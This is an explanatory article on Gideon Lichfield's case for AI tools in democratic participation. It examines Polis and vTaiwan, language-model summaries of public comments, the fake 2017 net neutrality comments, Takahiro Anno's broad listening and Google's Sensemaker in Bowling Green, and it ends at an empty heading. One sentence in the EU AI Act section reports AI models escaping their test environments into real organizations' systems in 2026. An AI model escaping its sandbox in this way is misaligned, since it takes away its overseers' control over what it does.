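# Gideon Lichfield on using AI tools to strengthen democratic participation

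## Lichfield's case for citizen participation between elections

Gideon Lichfield is a British journalist who writes Futurepolis, a newsletter about how to rebuild democratic government for the 21st century. He joined The Economist in 1996 and reported for it from Mexico City, Moscow, Jerusalem and New York. He then helped found the news site Quartz, edited MIT Technology Review from late 2017, and ran WIRED from March 2021 to August 2023. He began Futurepolis in 2024, according to the Ash Center's profile *Gideon Lichfield*. He held a policy fellowship at the center, a Harvard institute for democratic governance, in the 2025–26 academic year. He also consults for pro-democracy organizations, media outlets and tech companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gideon Lichfield*.

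Lichfield focuses on what citizens can do between elections, which for most people is very little beyond writing to a representative or attending a town hall meeting. He thinks artificial intelligence could help governments hear from far more people, but that the tools will achieve little unless politicians commit to act on what they hear and the process can resist manipulation. He bases this position on a diagnosis of what has gone wrong with democratic institutions, which he set out at length in two podcast interviews. The first was in 2025 with Riskgaming, a series from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, and the second was in 2026 with That Business of Meaning.

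### An eighteenth-century design

In That Business of Meaning's *Gideon Lichfield on Fairness & Storytelling*, Lichfield points out that systems of elected representation date from before the railways and the telegraph. News travelled slowly and there was no way to involve ordinary citizens in national decisions, so voters delegated those decisions to a small group. The designers also wanted the group to be small, because they thought educated, fairly prosperous men were the people competent to decide, and the American founders associated "democracy" with mob rule. Lichfield describes what people now call democracy as a "kludge", a series of later additions to a system built for another era and partly for another purpose.

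The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a similar argument. In *December's Reimagining Democracy Workshop* (2023), published on Schneier on Security, he imagined people landing on an alien planet and designing a government, and concluded that they would be unlikely to choose the systems in use today. He wrote that representative democracy was the best system people could conceive of with mid-eighteenth-century technology.

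This argument mixes two explanations of delegation that call for different remedies. If voters delegated because messages travelled by horse, faster communication removes the reason. But if the founders restricted participation because they distrusted the public, faster communication changes nothing, and the people who hold power today would have to agree to share it. In Lux Capital's *How America holds it all together*, Laurence Pevsner, one of the Riskgaming hosts, offered a third explanation, that a large country has too many people to fit in one room. Technology only partly solves that problem, because software can carry a million opinions to a ministry but can't give people the time to study the budget.

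Lichfield's second complaint is that voting gives people a voice "notionally" but does not involve them meaningfully in decisions or make them feel like citizens, by which he means feeling a sense of agency and community, and perhaps of responsibility. He describes democracy as shared problem solving, in which people who disagree about many things still have to settle a common problem, and accept the result because they trust the process. He finds this easier to picture in a town than in a nation because neighbours at least share the problem, although local governments tend to lack money and technical skill, and many have lost the newspaper that gave residents a common source of information.

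The third step in Lichfield's argument, on the role of experts, draws on the historian Sophia Rosenfeld's book *Democracy and Truth*. The book describes a tension between technocrats, whose job is to make well-informed decisions, and politicians, whose job is to work out what people want. A working democracy needs both. Lichfield says the technocratic class rose during the twentieth century, and its growing influence over the last few decades led many people to see decision-making as reserved for an unelected elite. In his account, progressive politicians increasingly sided with the experts, and a populist backlash followed.

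Lichfield calls this a hypothesis and says only that it "resonates". He cites no evidence that favors it over other explanations of populism, such as economic decline. But it explains why he wants more than better polling or more frequent votes. If the problem is that expertise and public opinion have diverged, the useful institutions will be ones where members of the public question experts and then have to weigh the trade-offs themselves.

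### The pace of lawmaking and the EU AI Act

Lichfield's remaining complaint is that lawmaking is too slow. Legislators bargain over a law for years, pass it, and then mostly leave it alone for decades, but the technology it describes may have changed before the final vote. In the 2025 interview, he gave the example of the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. He said that generative AI took off while lawmakers were drafting the Act, and they had to modify the text. He expected AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to come next, and he doubted that the Act had "any kind of conception" of what they might do.

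The history of the drafting supports Lichfield's argument. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, with tiers for unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. The final text came out in July 2024. Three years is slow, but the legislators covered the new technology before they finished the law.

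His picture of a law left unchanged after it passes fits this case less well, because the EU reopened the Act within two years. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, and they were signed on 8 July (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). One amendment responds to a new use of the technology by banning systems, including "nudification" apps, that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This ban took effect in December 2026 and brought the number of practices the Act prohibits to nine (European Commission, *AI Act*).

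Other amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028, seven years after the proposal. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement of the rules already in force began in August 2026. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time.

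The postponement happened because technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following these standards, but the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A faster parliament would not have prevented the delay, which arose during implementation, after the vote. This suggests that the speed of lawmaking and the competence of government are less separable than Lichfield's complaint about legislators implies.

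Events in 2026 supported his doubt about agents, as AI models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments and into the systems of real organizations. The EU says its rules already give regulators the tools they need, but Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far those powers extend. A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the first test of enforcement.

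### Who gets to take part

The processes Lichfield writes about differ mainly in how people come to take part and whether they talk to one another.

Deliberation means structured discussion in which people hear evidence and each other's reasons before reaching a conclusion. Lichfield gives the example of New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The city held ordinary town hall meetings about what to build on the site of the Twin Towers, with officials on a stage and hundreds of people in the seats. The meetings turned into grandstanding because nothing in the format led towards agreement. Carolyn Lukensmeyer, a veteran organizer of deliberative events, then ran a meeting for which the organizers invited 5,000 people to a convention center, sat them at tables and took them through a process for reaching consensus. The participants overwhelmingly rejected all six proposals for the site,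 and the city had to start again.

A citizens' assembly, or civic assembly, is a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population. Its members study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. The lottery usually has two stages. Organizers invite people at random, then pick from those who accept a smaller group that matches the population on age, gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status and sometimes location, according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*. Because people can decline the invitation, those who accept may be more trusting or more interested in politics than demographically similar people who decline. The method therefore reduces but does not eliminate self-selection, the bias that arises when participants are whoever chooses to turn up.

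Lichfield watched the end of one such assembly in Lexington, Kentucky, and described it in The Renovator's *The Lexington Experiment*. Three dozen residents spent several days over a month considering city council members' pay and reform of the city charter. They met council members and legal experts, held a public meeting, and finished with two long sessions of proposals and counter-proposals. They recommended raising council pay from about $42,000 to $59,987, the average local wage. They also recommended rules to hold members accountable, since nothing obliged members to attend meetings, and a review of the charter every eight years. Council members later voted to advance all three recommendations.

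The assembly cost $275,000, or about $7,600 per participant. Richard Young, whose organization CivicLex ran it, gave the figure in Futurepolis' *The Lexington Experiment, Part II*, and said that some assemblies raise $2 million or more to involve 40 or 50 people. The process left Young less sceptical of assemblies, but he still worries that funders will pay for one, declare it a success and stop there.

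In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Seattle tried it after the George Floyd protests of 2020, with what Lichfield recalled as about $25 million to $30 million, a tiny part of the city's spending. Participants are usually volunteers, and Pevsner objected that volunteers often hold more extreme views than the public and can steer money towards things the public would never have voted for. Lichfield largely agreed, saying that civic meetings have always attracted people with time on their hands and "the pots to stir". Neither gave figures for how much this distorts spending.

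Public comment periods let anyone send a government their views on a proposed rule or law, with no selection of participants. They can draw thousands or even millions of submissions from individuals, organized campaigns and bots, and commenters don't have to read what others wrote. However, somebody has to process all the submissions. When CivicLex gathered opinions for Lexington's city plan in 2022 through 509 separate conversations, its staff and the city's planners sorted 15,000 comments by hand. Language models, AI systems trained on text to write, sort and summarize it, might do much of this work.

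### Reform or replacement

Participation is the first of four reforms Lichfield wants. The second is a government that runs better, with simpler procedures and a less broken way of buying technology. Here he follows Jen Pahlka, who has written on the capacity of the American state. The third is public services as easy to use as those of a good consumer company. He cites Estonia, where the government can work out that somebody qualifies for a benefit and pay it without an application. The fourth is lawmaking that keeps up with technology, though he says he hasn't seen anybody work out how to do it.

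Lichfield wants better government services, citizen participation, and news media that leave people informed enough to take part, and he thinks these depend on each other. His friend Jon Alexander, who campaigns for deliberative democracy, is sceptical that better services would restore trust in government.

Lichfield sees citizen participation working alongside existing institutions. Asked to imagine good government in 30 or 40 years, he describes a country that probably still has a Congress, courts and a separate executive. Citizens' assemblies, with different members each time, would meet on specific questions and inform the work of an elected, full-time legislature.

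The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes much further. She argues in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* that elections systematically favour the wealthy, the well connected and the power-hungry, and shut out the people she calls "the shy". She would choose representatives by lot, and citizens could still vote on issues but not for politicians. In her book *Politics without politicians* (2026), the people selected would govern as temporary stewards. In 2025 Lichfield said that "maybe" Landemore wanted assemblies to take over the role of a parliament, and the book makes clear that she does.

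Landemore has a fair amount of evidence that randomly chosen citizens can do serious work. She cites close to 800 cases in which governments asked such bodies for recommendations, and the French climate convention, whose members produced 149 proposals. But these bodies made recommendations, and elected governments decided what to do with them. The record therefore supports Lichfield's version, in which assemblies advise, more directly than it supports hers. In *Policy by the People*, a review of her book, Porter judges that the experiments have worked, "well, kind of". Lexington's members struggled to finish even with two narrow questions, and Young doubts that an assembly is the right mechanism for broad policy. A permanent chamber chosen by lot would have more time and staff, so Lexington's experience hardly settles whether one could handle broad policy. Lichfield also worries that somebody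 determined enough could subvert even a lottery, and the temptation would surely grow if the assembly held real power.

His own position also has a weakness that Landemore could press. He says that politicians of every party have an incentive to keep things as they are, because they have learned to win under the present rules and new forms of participation threaten their control. Yet he leaves the final decision with them. His approach therefore depends on political commitment, a promise officials make before a process begins to answer or act on its results.

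That is also why he distrusts talk of technological solutions. When Pevsner asked whether there was one, Lichfield replied that "tech never actually solves the thing" and proposed the phrase "tech tools" instead. He then listed uses that excite him, including software that filters out bots and finds common themes in public comments, and Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. He warned that interested parties would try to game each of them. A year later he still held this view, telling That Business of Meaning that "the technology is always just a tool." He said AI could make government more responsive, or it could bury it in slop and help authoritarians watch people, depending on the choices people make and who has the power to make them.

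## Polis in Taiwan: finding statements that opposing groups share

In the 2025 interview on Lux Capital's Riskgaming podcast, Danny Crichton, the other host, brought up vTaiwan, a Taiwanese process for public consultation on policy. Lichfield then described Polis, which vTaiwan uses. He said people write statements about how to solve a problem and "upvote or downvote" each other's, and the design gives them a reason to write statements that will win as much agreement as possible. He added that the results depend on who takes part, and that only a small proportion of people in Taiwan, "quite Internet-savvy" ones, use the platform. He thought this made the results unrepresentative and limited their legitimacy.

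Lichfield's description of the mechanism is roughly right, but it leaves out that Polis, unlike an ordinary voting site, looks for agreement between people who otherwise disagree.

### How Polis works

A small American team began developing Polis in 2012. Contributors to Participedia trace the idea to communication problems in Iran's Green Revolution and the Occupy Wall Street protests. They report that the developers made the code open source after requests from the Taiwanese government in 2016. The developers describe the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021).

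An organizer posts a question, usually with a few starter statements for the first participants to vote on. Participants see other people's statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's. The developers have given several reasons for not allowing replies. Small and colleagues write that it stops individuals from dragging a conversation off topic. Colin Megill, one of the founders, told an audience in 2022 that most people on social media read but never write, because composing a post takes effort, so he wanted the main activity to be one that everybody could manage. In 2016 he had given a more technical reason, that leaving out replies produces a table of data a machine can analyze. The linguistic anthropologist Connor (2026) presents the last two explanations together in *Computing consensus*.

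The table has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

With a hundred statements, each person's opinions amount to a hundred numbers, which nobody can picture. Polis reduces them to two with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining difference, and plots everyone on those two axes. People who vote alike land close together. Those who voted on few statements would sit near the center for lack of data, so the software multiplies each person's distance from the center by the square root of the ratio of total statements to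 statements that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the center as they otherwise would.

A clustering algorithm then divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that gives the tightest and best separated clusters. It forms the groups from the votes alone, so nobody has to declare an allegiance. The organizers work out afterwards what views each group represents.

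Finally, Polis picks out the statements that set each group apart and the statements that all the groups accept. For the second list it uses a score that Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus, better known as group-informed consensus. For each group, the software calculates

(1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

and multiplies the results across groups. The fraction estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 make it start at one half when nobody has voted yet.

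Suppose a conversation has one group of 100 people and another of 50, and everybody votes on two statements.

| | Agree, group of 100 | Agree, group of 50 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90 | 10 | 67% | 91/102 × 11/52 ≈ 0.19 |
| Statement Y | 65 | 32 | 65% | 66/102 × 33/52 ≈ 0.41 |

More people support X than Y, so X would win a referendum. Polis ranks Y first because most people in both groups accept it, while four-fifths of the smaller group did not agree with X.

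Multiplying gives every group something close to a veto, which protects minorities, but it also lowers scores as the number of groups grows. With 80% support in every group, a statement gets about 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five. A pass adds to the bottom of the fraction and not to the top, so it lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does. With two groups, a new statement that only three people in each have seen and liked would also score 0.64, well above Y, so organizers need to check the number of votes behind a high score. Votes also don't record how much people care. Small and colleagues concede that Polis is poor at ranking priorities, and it doesn't make participants give up one thing they like to get another.

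"Upvote or downvote" is therefore a misleading shorthand, because it omits the pass option and suggests that the statement with the best total wins. Lichfield's point about the incentive is better supported. Polis is more likely to show participants statements that many people have already agreed with, so an acceptable statement reaches more of them. But the same rule also favors statements that help place people on the map, and those tend to be divisive.

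### The Uber consultation

Polis had its first large test in national policymaking in Taiwan in 2015. Members of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists, had started vTaiwan in response to the Sunflower Movement, a student-led protest that occupied the parliament in 2014. They wanted to understand the views of large crowds without moderating hard-to-follow threads in an online forum. vTaiwan's organizers would identify an issue, explain it to the public, run a consultation on Polis, hold face-to-face talks, and pass on the results so that they could lead to legislation.

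One of the issues was whether Uber should be allowed to operate in Taiwan. According to Small and colleagues, close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or redundant, which left 98. Of the participants, 1,238 cast at least seven votes.

The participants fell into two groups, for and against Uber. Opponents complained about public safety, lax regulation and unfair competition with taxis. Supporters thought Uber gave better service, had safer drivers and was regulated enough already. This division accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The second axis of the map, which mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, accounted for another 6.2%, so the map left out more than two-thirds of the variation.

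Both groups still supported a fair number of the same statements. They agreed that safety mattered, that drivers should have liability insurance, that regulation should be fair and that the quality of taxis was uneven. Nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport overall. Their agreement depended partly on wording, since Uber's opponents tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners but didn't dispute that the taxi service could be better. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this, and they have a point, since the pollster would have had to think of the acceptable wording in advance.

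Some of the agreement was superficial, however. Both sides put safety first but disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer, which a regulator would need to know. The agreement on insurance was more useful, because a ministry can require insurance.

Participants in vTaiwan had no power to write rules or laws themselves. Crichton described their discussions as input for a ministry when it makes rules, with changes to the law needing the legislature. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and a leading advocate of the process, has credited it with more. In a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said that vTaiwan alone had "passed half a dozen laws", along with regulations, including on Uber. In another ministry transcript, Tang also cited an amendment on electric scooters, which Tang thought had already passed.

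A consultation can't pass a law, so "passed" must mean that officials acted after consulting. Small and colleagues likewise write that Polis has directly affected legislation, but they trace the Uber statements only to the point where both groups agreed. Tang and the developers also have a stake in whether Polis is seen to have influenced the law. The case is good evidence that Polis can find concrete common ground in a bitter dispute, but weaker evidence that the common ground changed the rules, since a regulator might well have required insurance anyway.

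### Who took part

Polis deals rather well with Lichfield's complaint that civic meetings attract people with spare time, because a vote takes seconds and people can stop whenever they like. He worried that participants in Taiwan were still few and unusual.

The Uber case supports his first point. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so the consultation reached fewer than one in 10,000. Only about one participant in twenty wrote a statement, and more than a third left before casting seven votes.

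The organizers tried to recruit a broad range of participants. They invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers through stakeholder groups, and they bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of both sexes and from different parts of the country. But the advertisements couldn't reach people who don't use Facebook, and those who responded were still self-selected. Turnout matched or exceeded that of many opinion polls, as Small and colleagues say, but a poll of 1,200 people is informative because the pollster tries to sample the population, which recruiting 1,238 volunteers doesn't do. The developers have also noticed that younger, better educated and more technologically confident people enjoy the full opinion map while it puts others off, which fits Lichfield's description of the users.

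A self-selected crowd is close to useless for estimating what share of the public supports Uber. It is more useful to a government looking for a rule that both Uber drivers and taxi drivers could live with. That mainly requires enough of both to turn up, because the score gives a group of 50 the same weight as a group of 100. A lopsided crowd is therefore less of a problem for this method than for a poll.

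The formula cannot make up for missing people. If elderly passengers without smartphones never vote, they are not counted as a group, and a statement they would hate can still rank first. The near-veto also allows a kind of gaming that Lichfield worries about. A campaign that brought in enough people who all voted the same way could form its own cluster and block any statement it disliked. Moderators are the main safeguard, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on them to be benevolent.

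Taiwan's later consultations went beyond the original vTaiwan model. By 2021, Small and colleagues were describing Polis as part of Join, a successor platform to which half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed. That figure counts subscribers, who may never vote on anything, whereas the Uber figure counts people who took part. Join's size therefore does not by itself answer Lichfield's complaint about numbers.

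Tang also planned to use Polis for "alignment assemblies", which gather the public's views on how AI should behave. By 2024 the digital ministry was seeking representative participants for some consultations. That May, a member of the minister's office responsible for citizens' assemblies told Policy Lab, a British government team, that a deliberation held in March had been "statistically representative of the entire Taiwan" (transcript on archive.tw, 2024). This is the organizers' own description, but choosing participants to match the population is a more promising remedy for the problem Lichfield raises than any change to the Polis formula, because the bias comes from who takes part.

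### Whether Polis finds consensus

Polis saves people time partly by leaving out the exchange of reasons that deliberation requires. Participants see what others think, but they don't learn why unless a statement includes an argument. Connor argues that the developers have redefined consensus as a pattern that a computer finds in people's votes, rather than something people reach by talking, and that adding language models to Polis would produce "illusions of consensus".

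The article began with a complaint from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. His group tried Polis once and gave it up, partly over data protection but mainly because the software reported consensus among statements that had no substantive connection. He thinks real consensus requires people to meet and talk. Connor looked for similar public criticism and found none, so this part of the case relies on one user's complaint. Still, the problem he noticed follows from the software's design. Polis doesn't process the meaning of statements, which is why it worked in Chinese without modification, but also why it can't combine them into a coherent proposal.

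Christopher Small, another of the founders, said in a 2018 talk that different sides share some ground once you take out the political maneuvering and horse trading. Connor's deeper objection is that struggles over power and material interests are a normal part of democracy, and a method that treats them as noise will miss what people are fighting about. The Uber results give this objection some support, because agreement on liability insurance does not settle how much business taxi drivers should lose, which was always going to need bargaining.

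The evidence for the "illusions" comes from the developers' experiment in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). They gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, material from a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and asked it to write new statements likely to win consensus. Connor compared the six results with the ten residents' statements that had the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. Claude's statements were bland, such as "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents wanted cheaper internet service and better traffic flow on a named road. They also wanted a rule that officials connected to a project should abstain from voting on it, which 509 people supported and 23 opposed. Connor adds that Claude tended to make an unspecified "we" responsible for improvements, while the residents mostly directed their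 demands at local government.

The developers never put Claude's statements to the people of Bowling Green, so nobody knows whether residents would have agreed with them. Claude was also working from its own summary of the conversation, which left out the street names and the internet companies. Connor compared six untested statements with the ten most popular out of 896.

The comparison also weakens part of Connor's argument. The residents' statements came out of Polis too, and they are specific and at times angry. Participants agreed by 143 votes to 4 that too many developers who stood to gain financially were "calling the shots", so ordinary Polis voting did not hide that conflict. The experiment is a reason to be wary of letting a language model write the statements, but it does little to show that agreement on statements people wrote themselves is an illusion.

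Connor tried to contact the Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, but nobody responded. Polis's developers had acknowledged in the 2023 paper that language models bring risks as well as opportunities. They also said that models should not replace human participants, and that people must be told when a conversation includes model-written statements.

Some supporters of Polis accept de la Rive Box's point that the tool can supplement discussion but not replace it. The vTaiwan process was designed to follow the online vote with face-to-face talks, where people could argue over what a shared statement about fair regulation would require in practice.

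## Using language models to read and summarize public input

Polis keeps the reading manageable by limiting people to short statements and votes. But most of what the public sends a government is ordinary prose, and no official can read a million letters. In the 2025 interview with Lux Capital, Lichfield said AI tools could do work that wasn't really possible "when someone just had to sit and read through all the comments". The tasks he listed form a sequence, and each can go wrong in a different way.

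1. Filter out bots and spam. Software can easily find identical comments, but if it deletes them all, it will also delete real people who signed a form letter.
2. Judge which of the remaining comments are legitimate. Lichfield thought technology could do this only "to some extent", since the text of a comment doesn't prove that the person named at the bottom wrote it.
3. Group the comments by theme. A letter that makes three points may end up under one heading, and an unusual letter may fit under none.
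4. Identify points of agreement and division. Without votes, the software has only the comments to go on, so it can mistake an argument that people repeat often for one that most people accept.
5. Report the results to lawmakers and officials. Any summary leaves things out, and somebody who reads only the summary can't tell what is missing.
6. Tell the public what the government decided. A language model could send every commenter a courteous personal reply even if nobody in government had considered the comment.

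Errors also carry forward. A fake comment that survives the first two steps will count as a citizen's opinion in the fourth.

### The fake net neutrality comments

As an example of gaming, Lichfield cited "the net neutrality legislation", which he recalled had drawn "something like 12 or 14 million comments", most of them from bots. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster access to them. The comments were about a regulation rather than legislation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, asked for views on repealing its own rules, and then repealed them.

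He also underestimated the scale. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the commission received were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. "Bots" is a loose description of their source. A campaign funded by the broadband industry to support the repeal produced about 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old college student produced another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. The rest came from unknown sources.

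That leaves more than four million comments that the investigators did not count as fake. An agency that discarded all the comments would have ignored far more people than most consultations reach, so Lichfield is right that better filtering would be valuable. It would also have to be quick, as the attorney general did not publish these findings until May 2021, more than three years after the repeal.

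That month, the political scientist Henry Farrell and Bruce Schneier warned in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that the next campaign would be harder to spot. They wrote that investigators had detected the 2017 fakes because the comments were relatively crude, but that AI was making it possible to produce huge numbers of comments that seemed genuine. That was before ChatGPT. Today's models can cheaply give each of a million invented citizens a different town, job and grievance, so a search for duplicates won't find them. A detector for AI-written text wouldn't reliably separate fake commenters from real ones either, because a real person may use a chatbot to write a letter in a second language.

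An agency could check commenters' identities, which would make faking comments harder but would discourage some honest people, such as an employee who wants to comment on their own industry. Or it could stop treating the number of comments as evidence, since comments aren't votes and repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. If a model reduces eight million near-copies to one argument, faking them loses most of its value. Invented experiences are harder to handle, because fake comments from a thousand shopkeepers describing their losses would look like new information, and an agency might reasonably act on it.

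### Gaming and liquid democracy

Lichfield argues more broadly that every system of participation can be gamed, an idea he adopted from a speaker at a meeting on democratic innovation. He says people have learned to game the present system very well, and his main example is campaign finance. He says special interests will look for the weak point in whatever system comes next.

He applied this to liquid democracy when Danny Crichton brought it up. Under that system, people can vote directly or transfer their vote to anyone they trust, such as a friend or a professional guild, who can transfer it again. Lichfield replied that Americans already have a form of liquid democracy in which they can delegate only to a member of Congress. He thought that if people could choose any proxy, somebody would start buying votes, and interest groups would promote proxies who did not really represent the voters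 who chose them.

This is a fair objection, although lobbyists capture members of Congress too, and advocates of liquid democracy can answer that voters could take their votes back at once instead of waiting for an election. The chain of transfers seems to me the most fragile part, because a few proxies could end up holding hundreds of thousands of votes, and a lobbyist would only need to win over those few.

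Participation systems differ in how hard they are to game and how easily others notice it, so the claim that everything can be gamed doesn't help anybody choose between them. One student generated 7.7 million comments. Somebody who wanted to pack a citizens' assembly would have to corrupt the lottery or pressure several dozen people whom the organizers have met. By these measures, open comment is among the weakest forms of participation, and better software for reading the comments only partly makes up for that.

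### Takahiro Anno's broad listening

Lichfield's more hopeful example, which he had also covered in Futurepolis, was Takahiro Anno, a science fiction writer and software engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. Anno was 33 and had no party backing or money for advertising. In Lichfield's account, he used AI to collect people's opinions from social media and the web, drew on them to write a platform, put it online for comment, and used AI again to group the comments by theme. This is broad listening, which means using AI to collect and organize many people's views, as opposed to broadcasting one message to them.

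The campaign used Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute. It accepts tweets, survey answers or Polis results. A language model first splits each comment into separate opinions. The software then converts each opinion into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, so similar opinions get similar numbers. Nishio explains in *Talk to the City* that the software uses two statistical methods, UMAP to shorten these lists and HDBSCAN to find clusters of different densities. The user sees a map with a dot for each opinion, and the language model writes a label and summary for each cluster.

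Nishio, who worked on the map for Anno's campaign, had tried the tool a week before Anno's candidacy on public comments about AI and copyright sent to Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs. Nishio (2024) reports in *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation by Yasukazu Nishio* that the tool extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people, about three each.

Talk to the City's map looks like the one in Polis, but it arranges opinions by their content, whereas Polis arranges people by how they voted. A dense cluster therefore shows that many comments dealt with the same subject, not that their writers agreed. "Artists should be paid for training data" and "artists should not be paid for training data" may well appear side by side. The clustering method can also leave an isolated opinion outside every group, which is a problem for anyone looking for minority views.

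After the election, Nishio also pointed out that people who looked at the scatterplot had nowhere to discuss it except on Twitter, under a hashtag (*Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*). The campaign had collected people's opinions without getting them to talk to each other.

Lichfield guessed that Anno received comments in the thousands, "or maybe not even that many". Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, give more exact figures. An AI avatar trained on Anno's manifesto answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. Anno also posted the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose edits to each other's code, and accepted 87 changes. These changes are better evidence of listening to voters than the avatar's answers, which are closer to campaigning, although some of the changes were technical updates. One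 of the 87, which Anno adopted within a day, proposed public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus. He came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes.

Anno's team then built a chatbot that turns a conversation into a proposed edit, so people no longer needed to understand GitHub. The first full manifesto of his new party, Team Mirai, drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, including 190 from the chatbot. It accepted about 2% of the chatbot suggestions but most of the 200 or so that people filed directly. People who can use GitHub may write better edits, and some may have been close to the party. The chatbot brought in about 50 times as many suggestions as direct filing, but only about doubled the number accepted.

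The party also has an AI interviewer, which asks people follow-up questions about their views. By December 2025, its dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews and about 5,000 hours of interview time. That is an average of 37 minutes per interview, but Schneier and Sanders found that most conversations were short, so the total may include time when people had left the browser tab open. For a bill to shrink Japan's parliament, the software condensed more than 36,000 messages into 13 findings, with dozens of citations to individual interviews. The party publishes the interviews anonymously, so readers can check the findings against what people said.

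Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the tools' users may be self-selected and that the AI may give an incomplete or slanted version of their views. He therefore uses the tools to find perspectives he hadn't thought of, not to count votes, and he decides himself which proposals to adopt. This limit is sensible and would suit public comment periods too.

When Laurence Pevsner asked whether Anno had won, Lichfield said no. Anno later won an upper-house seat in July 2025, when Team Mirai received more than 1.5 million votes. In the 2026 lower-house election the party won nearly four million votes and 11 seats, according to Tech Policy Press' *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*. These results show that a party can build a following around these methods, but not that the methods improved its policies, since voters may have liked the party's youth or its promise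 of reform. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government, which Anno had run to lead, has also used broad listening, in developing its strategy for 2050.

### Google's tool in Bowling Green

A larger test took place in Warren County, Kentucky, which has about 150,000 people and expects 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, had gathered around 100 local leaders to plan for this growth. Jigsaw, a Google technology incubator, then approached him with a new AI tool called Sensemaker, according to PBS.

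For about a month in early 2025, the county used Polis to ask residents what they wanted to see over the next 25 years. Government Technology's *Bowling Green, Ky., Used AI to Drive Public Engagement* reports 7,890 participants. They submitted 3,940 ideas and voted on them more than a million times, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. The organizers promoted the exercise in churches and mosques and handed out material in several languages.

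Carolyn Lukensmeyer, who ran the New York meeting on the World Trade Center site, says 10% of the community took part. That figure fits the city of Bowling Green, but the exercise covered the whole county, where the share was about 5%. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, also writes that the participants closely mirrored the community's demographics and were not the "usual suspects" of public meetings. She gives no demographic breakdown, and the participants still chose to take part.

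Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* describes Sensemaker's three stages. The software first prompts Gemini, Google's language model, to identify topics and subtopics and sort every statement into them. In Bowling Green this produced 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Gemini then summarizes each subtopic using only the statements in it, and writes an overview from those summaries. Finally, the software uses the votes to identify statements in each subtopic that had high agreement or disagreement.

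The last stage is the most reliable because it relies on counting, which anyone with the data can repeat. In the net neutrality and Talk to the City cases, a model has to infer agreement from the text. The overview is less reliable, since an idea appears there only if two rounds of summarizing keep it, and the first round may drop a statement that Gemini puts under the wrong subtopic.

Sensemaker found that at least 80% of respondents could agree on 2,370 of the 3,940 ideas, or 60%, according to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*. But the million votes came to about 250 per idea on average, so "respondents" means the few hundred people who voted on a given idea, not all 7,890 participants. As usual with Polis, participants also didn't have to choose between popular ideas.

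### Whether the summaries are accurate

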